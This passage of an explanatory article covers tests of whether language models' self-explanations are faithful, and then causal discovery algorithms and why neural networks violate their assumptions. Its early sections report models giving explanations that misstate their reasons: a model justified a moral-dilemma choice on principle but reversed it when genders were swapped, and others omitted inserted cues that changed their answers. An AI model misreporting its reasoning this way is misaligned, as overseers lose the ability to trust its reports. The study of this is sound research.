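The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped observers predict the answers of every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. NSG ranged by subject from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. But it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

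To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. So explanations from a model with no access to the original model's decision process provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

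Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged self-knowledge. It could also come from stable habits, such as giving a lot of weight to age, that shape both a model's explanations and its later answers. The explanations would then help observers even if the model had no access to how it made a particular decision.

### One explanation, two opposite scores

The invented headache classifier shows how much the results of these two tests can differ. It outputs "migraine" exactly when a post mentions light sensitivity. Suppose its explanations always attributed the label to whether the post mentioned a headache. An observer who believed this would predict 160 of the 200 labels correctly, or 80%, compared with 50% for someone who guessed "migraine" every time. The NSG would be 0.30/0.50, or 60%.

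The same explanation would score −1 on Matton and colleagues' measure, because headache, which has no effect, appears in every explanation and light sensitivity, which has a large effect, appears in none.

Mayne and colleagues take their cases from real data, in which features are correlated, so an explanation can earn credit for naming a feature that is only correlated with one the model used. They had good reasons for using real cases, since editing one concept at a time can't show how concepts work in combination and can produce implausible patients, as they found when they applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer data. But a test of whether a model used race or gender needs to separate those concepts from others correlated with them.

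Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a narrower test in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or phrase into a question, record whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion, and use the correlation between the two as their score. Llama and Qwen models learned to predict well which insertions would change their answers, but still failed to mention those insertions in their explanations. Rewarding the models for mentioning an insertion exactly when it changed the answer raised the correlation from near zero to as high as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new datasets but mostly not to a different type of insertion. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence, so the result is little evidence that they would report other reasons for their answers.

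Counterfactual self-explanations are easier to check, because the model has to edit the text so that its own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeed more often. Prompts that guided the models with rationales produced smaller edits that agreed better with human judgement, but these edits changed the models' answers less often. A successful edit shows one change that is enough to alter the answer, but other concepts in the text may matter just as much.

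Asking a classifier for an explanation can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that such requests affect accuracy. If a hospital's classifier normally gives only a label, an explanation that staff request later may describe a different decision from the one they acted on.

### Testing stated reasoning inside the network

All of these tests treat the model as a closed box. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look inside it. They have a model answer a question directly, then answer it again after writing out its reasoning. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations at the point of each answer into a list of active features, which the researchers treat as concepts. They then remove the features that the two runs share and measure how much the probability of the direct answer falls:

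Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removal)

A large drop is their evidence that the reasoning engages the same internal concepts that the direct answer depends on.

Across five models and four sets of questions on arithmetic, logic and science, the two runs shared many features. The amount of overlap was a weak predictor of the effect of removing the shared features. When overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median effect was 54%, compared with about 50% overall. Still, removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other active features at random, and the drop was usually largest in the middle to late layers.

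Wang and colleagues include only cases in which both runs give the same answer. Some of the shared features may therefore represent only that answer, and removing them would lower its probability whatever the written reasoning said. Removal can also produce activations unlike any the network normally computes, an objection Kumar and Ahuja raise against such tests. Δp also doesn't measure whether the written reasoning mentions the shared concepts. In a case study, some features that mattered to the answer never appeared in the text.

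### From effects on the output to the computation inside

Measuring a concept's effect can show that an explanation is false without anyone looking inside the network. If swapping two applicants' genders changes the model's choice and nothing else in the question has changed, gender influenced the choice, and any explanation that rules gender out is false.

Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because it covers only the texts and values the researchers tried. Gender may have no effect on a model's choice when one applicant is clearly better, but may affect it when the applicants are evenly matched.

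Neither result identifies the mechanism. In the bake-sale question, Matton and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may generally avoid choosing when a question mentions social groups. It may instead have seen many similar questions about rich and poor people in training, with "undetermined" as the right answer. Either would produce the same change when the researchers removed the men's wealth. Questions about unfamiliar social groups might help to distinguish the two, but the answers would not show which parts of the network produce them. Cheah and colleagues therefore describe observable influence as a proxy for internal computation.

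## What does causal discovery do, and what must be true for it to work?

Causal discovery takes a table of observations, with one row per case and one column per variable, and infers a graph of which variables affect which others. Measuring a concept's effect, by contrast, means changing something and running the classifier again.

Such a graph would be useful because, as the headache example showed, a correlation alone doesn't predict what an intervention will do. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes that are equally correlated with a physical trait. Switching off gene A reduces the trait, but switching off gene B has no effect, because gene B only shares a cause with the trait.

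### Independence and equivalent graphs

Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases that share the third variable's value. Suppose migraine causes both headache and light sensitivity, and nothing else links the two symptoms. Among all patients, the symptoms are correlated because of their shared cause. Among migraine patients alone, knowing who has a headache doesn't help predict who is light-sensitive, and the same is true among patients without migraine.

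Other graphs imply the same pattern.

| Graph | Symptoms among all patients | Symptoms given migraine |
|---|---|---|
| headache ← migraine → light sensitivity | dependent | independent |
| headache → migraine → light sensitivity | dependent | independent |
| headache ← migraine ← light sensitivity | dependent | independent |
| headache → migraine ← light sensitivity | independent | dependent |

A doctor would reject the second and third graphs, but independence tests on these three variables cannot rule them out, however many patients take part. The first three graphs form an equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. In the fourth graph, migraine is a collider, a variable that two arrows point to. Two graphs belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not connected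 by an arrow.

We can find the independences in larger graphs with a rule called d-separation. A path between two variables is blocked if it runs through a non-collider that we hold fixed. It is also blocked if it runs through a collider and we hold fixed neither the collider nor any of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent.

### The PC algorithm on two coins

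The best-known discovery algorithm is PC, whose name comes from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works backwards from independences to an equivalence class. To see it succeed, take two fair coins, A and B, each with the value 0 or 1. A device outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if either coin is 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. In 400 trials, we would expect these counts of output 1:

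| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| A = 1 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

PC starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes connections based on tests of independence. It first tests each pair with no other variable held fixed. Coin A is 1 half the time whether B is 0 or 1, so PC removes the connection between the coins and records that it held nothing fixed when it did so. The output is 1 in 90% of trials when A is 1 and in 50% when A is 0, so PC keeps the connection between A and the output. It also keeps the connection between B and the output.

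PC then repeats the tests while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on until no variable has enough neighbours left to hold fixed. With B fixed at 0, the output is 1 in 90% of trials when A is 1 and in 10% when A is 0. PC therefore keeps the connection between A and the output and, by symmetry, the one between B and the output.

The next step looks for colliders, which are variables that two arrows point into. Each coin is connected to the output but not to the other coin, and PC found the coins independent without holding the output fixed. It therefore points both arrows into the output. The counts support this, because the coins are dependent when the output is 1. Among those 280 trials, A is 1 in 90 of the 180 where B is 1 (0.5) and in 90 of the 100 where B is 0 (0.9). If B didn't produce the output, A probably did. If the arrows pointed any other way, the coins would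 be dependent overall and independent given the output.

Finally, PC directs any other connections it can. Suppose we add a lamp that usually lights up when the output is 1. Given the output, the lamp is independent of both coins, so PC connects it only to the output. An arrow from the lamp to the output would create a new collider, which the tests have ruled out, so the arrow must point to the lamp. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Yu, Li and Liu, 2016) lists four rules of this kind, which together find every arrow that all members of the equivalence class share. PC leaves the other connections undirected.

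All of this depends on the tests being correct. Yu and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs an average of at least five or ten cases for each combination of values. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so a test involving all ten would need more than 5,000 cases. An early mistake can also cause later ones, because the connections PC removes determine which tests it runs next and which colliders it finds.

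### What the data must satisfy

The coin example is an easy case because it meets every assumption that PC makes. One of these is the Markov condition, which *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) defines as the requirement that every variable be independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. This condition lets an algorithm treat a correlation as a sign of some causal connection. It can fail when variables overlap in meaning. If a dataset has columns for "fever" and "high temperature", they are correlated because they describe nearly the same thing. Neither causes the other, but PC would connect them.

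The faithfulness condition is the converse. It says that the data contain no independences except those that the Markov condition implies. Without it, two variables can be uncorrelated even though one affects the other. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, analyse a three-variable model in which this happens. In an invented version, exercise increases appetite, appetite increases weight, and exercise also reduces weight directly:

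appetite = 0.5 × exercise + noise

weight = 0.8 × appetite − 0.4 × exercise + noise

The total effect of exercise on weight is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0, so the two are uncorrelated. PC therefore removes the connection between them without holding appetite fixed, which leads it to treat appetite as a collider. Its graph is exercise → appetite ← weight, which omits the arrow from exercise to weight and reverses the arrow from appetite to weight. Deterministic and exclusive-or relationships, both common in computation, can also violate the condition.

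Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. If nobody measured the cause that gene B shares with the trait, PC would connect the gene to the trait. In the 200 invented patients' posts, PC would also connect headache to the label if those were the only two columns, even though the classifier uses only light sensitivity.

PC also assumes that the causal graph is acyclic, so no variable affects itself through a chain of other variables. Pain can disturb sleep and poor sleep can worsen pain, but an acyclic graph can include an arrow for only one of these effects.

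Every row should be an independent draw from the same process. If one patient contributes 50 posts, the tests count them as 50 separate pieces of evidence, and that patient's habits can look like general patterns. Combining different sources can also create misleading correlations. If coughs and rashes are both more common at one of two hospitals, they will be correlated in the combined data even if they are unrelated within each hospital.

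Selection can also create correlations. If someone kept only the trials with output 1, coin A would be 1 in 50% of the trials where B is 1 and in 90% of those where B is 0. PC would then connect two unrelated coins. Hospital records are selected in a similar way, since people come to hospital because of their symptoms.

Measurement errors weaken PC's ability to remove connections. In the earlier example, an annotator missed light sensitivity in a fifth of the posts that conveyed it, so headache still predicted the label after accounting for the annotations. Given enough posts, PC would keep the connection between headache and the label.

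The last assumption is that the test or equation suits the functional form of the relationships in the data. For numerical data, researchers often use Fisher's Z test, which measures linear correlation. If too little and too much of a hormone both cause fatigue, the linear correlation between the hormone and fatigue can be zero, and PC would remove a real connection.

### Other ways to search for a graph

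PC is a constraint-based method because it treats each independence as a constraint on the graph. A score-based method instead searches for the graph with the best score, which rewards fit to the data and penalizes each extra connection. The number of possible acyclic graphs grows too fast to score them all, from 29,281 for five variables to more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. GES, a widely used score-based method, therefore adds and removes connections step by step, making the change that most improves the score at each step.

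PC and GES can't distinguish between the members of an equivalence class. LiNGAM can, because it makes stronger assumptions about the equations, namely that they are linear and that their noise doesn't follow a bell curve. If A causes B, subtracting A's effect from B leaves a remainder that is independent of A. Fitting the equation in the wrong direction, with B as the cause, leaves a remainder that depends on B. LiNGAM can therefore determine the direction of an arrow even when there are only two variables.

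NOTEARS, published in 2018, turned the search over graphs into a problem that standard numerical optimization can handle. It stores the strength of every possible arrow in a table W and adjusts all the entries together to reduce the squared error in predicting each variable from the others, subject to

h(W) = Tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here d is the number of variables, and W∘W is W with every entry squared. The k-th power of W∘W has a non-zero diagonal entry whenever some variable can reach itself in k steps. The exponential adds up all these powers, and the trace Tr sums the diagonal, so h(W) is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. For two variables with arrows of strength w and v in opposite directions, h is 2cosh(wv) − 2, which is about 1.09 when both strengths are 1 and zero when either arrow is missing.

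DAGMA (2022) works similarly but uses the constraint

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s = 0

where s is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. Later methods replace the linear equations with neural networks.

FCI, a relative of PC, drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. Its graphs can show that two variables share a hidden cause, or that the data can't determine how they are related. For the two coins, FCI would report that the output causes neither coin, but leave open whether each coin affects the output or only shares an unmeasured cause with it. PC can direct its arrows from the coins to the output only because it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

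The d-separation rule can give wrong answers when a graph has cycles and the relationships are non-linear. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (Forré and Mooij, 2018) replaces it with σ-separation. The paper's σ-connection graphs have ordinary arrows, double-headed arrows for hidden common causes, and undirected edges that track variables already held fixed. The graphs also record which variables belong to the same loop. Under σ-separation, holding a non-collider fixed blocks a path only if the path follows an arrow from that variable out of its loop.

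For example, suppose stress worsens pain, street noise worsens sleep, and pain and poor sleep worsen each other. Under d-separation, stress and street noise must be independent when pain and sleep are held fixed. Under σ-separation, they may still be dependent, because pain and sleep form a cycle. In graphs without cycles, the two rules are equivalent.

Forré and Mooij's algorithm gives each test result a weight and uses a logic solver to find the graph that conflicts least with the results. It handles cycles, hidden causes, non-linear relationships and data from several experiments. It still assumes that there is no selection bias and that a version of the faithfulness condition holds. Forré and Mooij demonstrated it only on simulated data.

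### Arrows that depend on the units

NOTEARS and similar methods did remarkably well in simulations, and *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) identifies a reason that may not carry over to real data. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so variance tends to increase from causes to effects. The paper defines varsortability as the share of causal paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one where they start. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the paper's linear simulations.

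Methods that minimize squared error can exploit this pattern. With two variables, the error of the graph X → Y is

MSE(X → Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y | X)

where the second term is the variance left in Y after predicting it from X. Suppose that A has variance 1 and that B equals A plus noise of variance 1. Then B has variance 2. The error is 1 + 1 = 2 for A → B and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for B → A, so the method chooses the right direction. Now suppose that A is a length and we switch from centimetres to millimetres, which multiplies its variance by 100. The errors become 100 + 1 = 101 and 2 + 50 = 52, and the arrow reverses.

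With two variables and linear predictions, the method always draws the arrow from the variable with lower variance to the one with higher variance. The variance of a yes-or-no concept depends only on how common it is. A concept present in 10% of texts has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in half of them. Between these two, the method would draw the arrow from the rarer concept to the more common one, whatever their real relationship.

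To test their explanation, Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. The baseline matched NOTEARS and a similar method called GOLEM on the usual simulated data. When they standardized the data, giving every variable the same variance, NOTEARS and GOLEM failed to recover either the true graph or its equivalence class.

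Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, compared twelve algorithms on data that broke one assumption at a time. The table gives results for 2,000 cases and ten variables, with linear relationships in every row except the last. Each figure is the average number of connections one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph.

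| Data | PC | NOTEARS | DAGMA | Sorting by variance | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| Effects that cancel | 13.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 12.4 | 26.1 |
| Two sources with different noise | 13.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 17.9 | 26.3 |
| Hidden common causes | 18.1 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 17.6 | 27.9 |
| Values that depend on earlier ones | 14.5 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 27.9 |
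| Measurement error | 19.4 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 |
| Standardized variables | 12.4 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 30.7 | 26.7 |
| Non-linear relationships | 17.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 28.3 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that methods such as NOTEARS and DAGMA are robust to most broken assumptions except a change of scale. But the data in most of the other rows still have the variance pattern, so the methods' lead over PC may depend on information that real data lack. Sorting by variance did much worse than NOTEARS here, which suggests that NOTEARS uses more information from the scale than just the order of the variances.

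All these figures are probably optimistic. Yi and colleagues chose each method's settings to suit the dataset, which people can't do when they don't know the true graph. They also scored PC's undirected connections as if PC had directed them correctly.

### How often effects nearly cancel

The standard defence of the faithfulness condition is that exact cancellation almost never happens. If the strengths of the arrows are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of a total effect of exactly zero is zero. Uhler and colleagues point out that this defence is weak when data are limited, because a tiny correlation is hard to distinguish from zero. With n cases, this problem affects correlations much smaller than about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.01 for 10,000 cases and 0.001 for a million.

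They therefore studied a stricter condition, in which every correlation that should be non-zero, with or without other variables held fixed, must be larger than some threshold λ. They generated random graphs of ten variables, each connected to two others on average, and drew the connection strengths uniformly at random from −1 to 1. Nearly all the graphs violated the condition at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01, and about 70% at 0.001.

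A single correlation that is too small counts as a violation, so much of the graph may still be recoverable. PC also doesn't run every test, but the proportion with a violation fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only correlations between directly connected variables, with a limited number of other variables held fixed.

Even a tree, in which only one route joins any two variables, often contains an arrow too weak to detect. For a tree with p variables, the share of violations is at least

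1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

which is 61% for ten variables and over 99% for fifty when λ is 0.1. Excluding weak arrows greatly reduces the problem in trees. It hardly helps in graphs with many routes between the same variables, because strong effects can cancel too. The exact percentages depend on how Uhler and colleagues drew the strengths, and real systems may be kinder or harsher.

Neural networks do not avoid this problem. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested a neural method under favorable conditions, on 90 simulated datasets with five variables each. The networks had the same form as the equations that generated the data, and the researchers scored every possible graph, so they could not miss the best-scoring one. With 8,000 cases, almost 25% of the connections were still wrong on average. The method recovered the right equivalence class for 35 of the 90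 datasets, only one more than with 2,500 cases.

Olko and colleagues also tested four published neural methods on ten-variable graphs. More data did not consistently improve the results, and the methods made more mistakes on datasets with more near-violations. The number of mistakes had a rank correlation of −0.46 with an estimate of the largest λ that each dataset satisfied. Given the size of that correlation, other factors, such as how the methods search, could also have contributed to the errors, but the five-variable experiment shows that a perfect search would not be enough. They conclude that the field needs a different approach.

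### Remedies

One remedy is for the algorithm to leave doubtful arrows undirected. Suppose a doctor prescribes one of two equally effective brands of painkiller, and patients are equally likely to skip either. The prescription affects what the patient takes (the first brand, the second or nothing), and what the patient takes affects the pain. But the choice of brand has no effect on the pain, so the prescription and the pain are independent whether or not we hold fixed what the patient takes. Because PC finds this independence without holding anything fixed, it wrongly treats what the patient takes as a collider, which implies that the later pain affects which medicine the patient took.

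Ramsey and colleagues introduced Conservative PC, which adds a check before directing the arrows. It looks at every set of neighbouring variables that makes the outer two independent. If the middle variable is in none of these sets, it is a collider, and if it is in all of them, it is not. If it is in only some, as in the painkiller example, the algorithm marks the three variables as ambiguous.

In simulations with up to 100 variables and 1,000 cases each, conservative PC drew far fewer false arrowheads than PC and missed about the same number of real ones. It marked about 30% of the relevant triples as ambiguous in sparse graphs and 40% in denser ones. It still assumes that directly connected variables are always dependent, and the exercise example violates this part of the faithfulness condition. Exercise and weight are independent only when appetite is not held fixed, so conservative PC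 would reverse the same arrow as PC.

Knowing the order of causes in advance avoids that mistake. Uhler and colleagues note that the faithfulness problem then disappears, because we only have to check whether each arrow's strength is zero. If exercise comes before appetite and appetite before weight, predicting weight from the other two recovers the strengths −0.4 and 0.8.

Experiments can determine causal directions that observational data leave unresolved. Yu and colleagues describe methods that change one variable and check which of the variables joined to it by undirected edges respond. Olko and colleagues cite work suggesting that data from interventions can replace the faithfulness condition, although they did not test this themselves.

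Only some experiments would reveal PC's errors. Randomly assigning people to exercise would leave their average weight unchanged, which would seem to confirm PC's omission of an arrow between exercise and weight. A drug that suppressed appetite would reduce weight, which would show that PC had reversed the arrow between appetite and weight. To find the direct effect of exercise on weight, an experimenter would have to vary exercise while holding appetite fixed.

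## Which of these assumptions does a neural network break?

Researchers developed causal discovery for systems such as patients, genes and economies, where chance affects each variable separately, unlike in a trained network. The assumption that the graph has no cycles holds for a network's components, because information moves only forward during a single pass. The faithfulness condition and causal sufficiency are much harder to defend.

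### The text determines every activation

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) writes the computation in layer l of a simple network as

zₗ = Wₗaₗ₋₁ + bₗ

aₗ = σ(zₗ)

Here aₗ is the list of activations in the layer, Wₗ and bₗ are fixed weights, and σ is a simple function. These equations form a structural causal model with no noise term, and its only outside input is the text. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, activations become random only when someone samples the texts or the interventions.

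In *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) explain why deterministic relationships are a problem for PC. Suppose that X affects Y, Y affects Z, and Y is a function of X. Once X is known, Y gives no further information about Z, so Y and Z are independent given X. X and Z are also independent given Y, because X affects Z only through Y. PC therefore deletes both links to Z.

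In a hypothetical classifier, X is how a post conveys light sensitivity, Y is a unit that responds to any sign of it, and Z is a later unit that also depends on the rest of the post.

| Light sensitivity (X) | Unit Y | Posts in which unit Z is active |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | active | 90% |
| Implied | active | 90% |
| Absent | inactive | 10% |

Y never varies within a row, so PC finds no dependence between Y and Z when it holds X fixed. The first two rows have the same value of Y and the same percentage for Z, so PC finds no dependence between X and Z when it holds Y fixed. The resulting graph connects X to Y but leaves Z unconnected, even though activating Y raises Z's activity from 10% to 90%.

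The problem is worse if Z is also deterministic and each of the three variables determines the other two. Every pair is then independent given the third. PC deletes the first two connections it tests and keeps the last only because there is no neighbour left to hold fixed. The graph therefore depends on the order of the columns in the table.

Tests on real activations may avoid this collapse, but only because of their own limitations. When Y is a curved function of X, a test of linear correlation doesn't fully account for X's effect on Y, so it may still find a dependence between Y and Z with X held fixed. Whether a connection survives then depends partly on the shape of the functions, not just on which unit feeds which.

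*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several earlier remedies. One removes all deterministic variables, which in a network would mean removing every activation. Others add tests for deterministic relations but still recover only an equivalence class.

### Coarse concepts share the rest of the text

The table doesn't have to include every activation. If the variables are a few yes-or-no concepts and the label, many different posts will share the same concept values, and the classifier may label them differently. The relationships then look noisy, and PC's tests can work again.

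This removes exact determinism, but the apparent noise comes from the rest of the text, which can affect several variables at once and so violate causal sufficiency.

Suppose half of all patients write emphatically. One unit responds to headache and another to light sensitivity, and words such as "unbearable" strengthen both responses. Among posts that mention both symptoms, each unit is highly active in 80% of the emphatic posts and 20% of the plain ones, depending on separate details of the wording. The light-sensitivity unit is then highly active in 68% of the posts where the headache unit is too, and in 32% of the others. PC would connect the two units, although neither affects the other.

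Adding a column for emphasis would remove this connection. But posts also differ in length, formality, the patient's age and much else. Each new column explains more of what looked like noise, and a complete description of the text would again determine every activation. So leaving variables out can violate causal sufficiency, but adding enough of them to prevent this can violate faithfulness. FCI allows for hidden common causes, but it still relies on faithfulness.

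### Exactly one of two concepts

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) studies a failure that noise does not fix. An exclusive-or rule gives "yes" when exactly one of two conditions is true. A hypothetical sarcasm detector might use this rule, labelling a restaurant review "sarcastic" when it praises a bad meal or complains about a good one. The table shows how many of 400 reviews get that label.

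| | Good meal | Bad meal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Negative wording | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Half of the positively worded reviews are labeled "sarcastic", and so are half of the negatively worded ones. The label is also "sarcastic" for half of the reviews of good meals and half of the reviews of bad meals. PC finds that every pair of variables is independent, so it deletes all three connections in its first round and never tests a pair with the third variable held fixed. Its graph shows neither concept affecting the label, even though changing either one flips the label of every review.

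Marx and colleagues use a version in which random errors affect the answer, and each pair of variables is still independent.

Real reviews wouldn't be so evenly balanced, but a small imbalance only partly solves the problem. If 60% of the meals were good, and the wording were still evenly split and unrelated to the meal, the detector would label 40% of the positively worded reviews "sarcastic" and 60% of the negatively worded ones. PC would then connect the wording to the label. It still wouldn't connect the meal to the label, because half of the reviews would be labeled "sarcastic" whether the meal was good or bad.

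Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, which allows for connections that an algorithm can detect only by testing two variables jointly against a third. When the three variables are related by exclusive-or, each is the exclusive-or of the other two, so the independences can't show which one is the effect. This isn't a problem for a classifier, because we know that the label comes last. An algorithm using this assumption can still miss rules that combine three or more concepts. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) presents a working method based on a relaxed assumption. The method recovers connections that show up only in joint tests, but it also adds false connections, wrongly excludes real ones and sometimes doesn't finish running.

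### Paths that cancel and parts that compensate

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) argues that exact cancellation is likely in systems that engineers or evolution have made stable. For example, gene A may affect gene C directly, while gene B compensates so that suppressing A has no visible effect on C.

Training might produce something similar in a network. A language model scores each possible next token by adding up contributions from many components. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured these contributions in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution, so those in favour must have totalled about eight times the net. Large effects therefore offset each other at the output. But two paths can cancel in the way that misleads PC only if they start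 from the same cause, and Oskin's totals don't show whether the offsetting contributions do.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found opposing paths that do start from the same cause. They had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). They then measured how much each later unit r supported the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

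E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The term own_r is the support that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ_r is the effect of their signal through unit r. If own_r is 0.2 and γ_r is −0.5, the unit normally counts against the correct verdict (−0.3) but counts in its favour (0.2) once the core signal is gone.

Of the 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the share of negative slopes may not be typical of the whole network. The cancellation was only partial, since the core neurons still had a large effect on the verdict. Partial cancellation doesn't violate the faithfulness condition, though it makes connections harder to detect.

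Compensation also complicates experiments that remove a component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the right name. Removing all three changes the gap between the two names' scores, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

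Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the network is intact. Both can have the same activation and the same influence on the output, and removing either alone changes nothing. A table of activations from ordinary texts is unlikely to distinguish them, because the main heads are working in every row. The researchers instead measure each head's effect with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A real backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

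Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backup heads were already counteracting the main ones, and that removing the main heads releases this opposition rather than switching the backups on. In the same GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach each fitted a straight line with a negative slope. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers some support for both accounts. In Pythia-410M, as the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, the backup response grew while other heads' suppression of copying faded almost to zero. The distinction matters for causal discovery because a head that always counteracts another leaves traces in ordinary data, while a dormant backup may leave none.

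### Choosing the variables

Many studies of activations look at the features of one layer at one position in the text. In the equations above, each unit in a layer depends only on the layer below, so units in the same layer don't affect each other. The same is true in Oskin's equations for the feed-forward units of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A sparse autoencoder also computes all its features from the same activations.

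Two features of the same layer can be strongly correlated because they share causes in the layers below. If the table leaves out those layers, PC will connect the two features, and any arrow between them will wrongly imply that one affects the other in the computation.

Whether an attention head can affect a feed-forward unit in its own layer depends on the network's design. In GPT-2 it can, because the heads in a layer write their results before the feed-forward units read them. Oskin notes that in the Pythia models the heads and feed-forward units read the same input, so it can't.

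The choice of variables isn't unique either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a change of basis gives another causal model that describes the same network equally well. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the classifier's score equals h₁. If we describe the layer by the sum s = h₁ + h₂ and the difference d = h₁ − h₂ instead, the score becomes (s + d)/2, so the causal graph has two arrows into the score rather than one.

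A graph of thousands of units would be unreadable. Merging many activations into one variable, such as their average, makes the graph smaller, but Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* that a graph of such averages need not match the graph of the original groups. Merging can make variables independent even when the original groups are not. Suppose a group contains two unrelated activations, a and b, with the same variance, and a later unit computes a − b. The average of a and b is uncorrelated with a − b, so a correlation test finds no link, even though the group completely determines the later unit.

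Merging can also hide an independence. Suppose an earlier unit A affects only a, and a later unit C depends only on a. A and C are then independent when a is held fixed, but not when only the average of a and b is held fixed, because a can still vary if b varies in the opposite direction. PC would then connect A directly to C, as if the effect bypassed the group.

Other summaries have similar problems. Ninad and colleagues give the example of keeping only each group's first principal component, the direction in which its activations vary most. This removes the causal link from the data if the link runs through a component with less variance.

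Including both an average and the activations it is computed from doesn't help. If an effect depends only on the average, then the average is independent of the effect given the activations, and the activations are independent of the effect given the average. *Factored space models* (2024) argues that no causal graph has exactly this pattern of independences.

Ninad and colleagues prefer to treat each group as a single variable with many components and to test whole groups for independence. This keeps all the information, but the tests become unreliable when groups are large. In a simple feedforward network, using whole layers as groups would also bring back determinism, because each layer completely determines the next.

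### What a network offers in return

In other ways, a network is far easier to study than a patient or an economy, partly because we know the order of computation. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) points out that the faithfulness condition doesn't generally identify such an ordering, but the network's architecture provides one for the components. *Recursive Causal Discovery* (2024) explains that finding the graph with the best score becomes tractable with an ordering. An ordering also prevents the mistake that cancelling paths caused in the exercise example.

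Determinism is a problem even when the order of the variables is known. *Mask2Cause* (2026) assumes that causes always come before their effects, but still has to assume that the system isn't deterministic. Suppose X and Y each determine the other, and both come before Z. They predict Z equally well, so the data can't show which of them has an arrow to Z.

The order also leaves many possible arrows. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which allows 9,504 arrows between heads in different layers. The order applies only to components, not to concepts such as headache and light sensitivity, so the architecture determines little about a concept graph except that the label comes last.

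A second advantage is that we can run a network on as many texts as we like. This lowers the threshold in the strict version of the faithfulness condition. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) gives the threshold that PC needs as roughly

λ ≈ √(log(p) / n)

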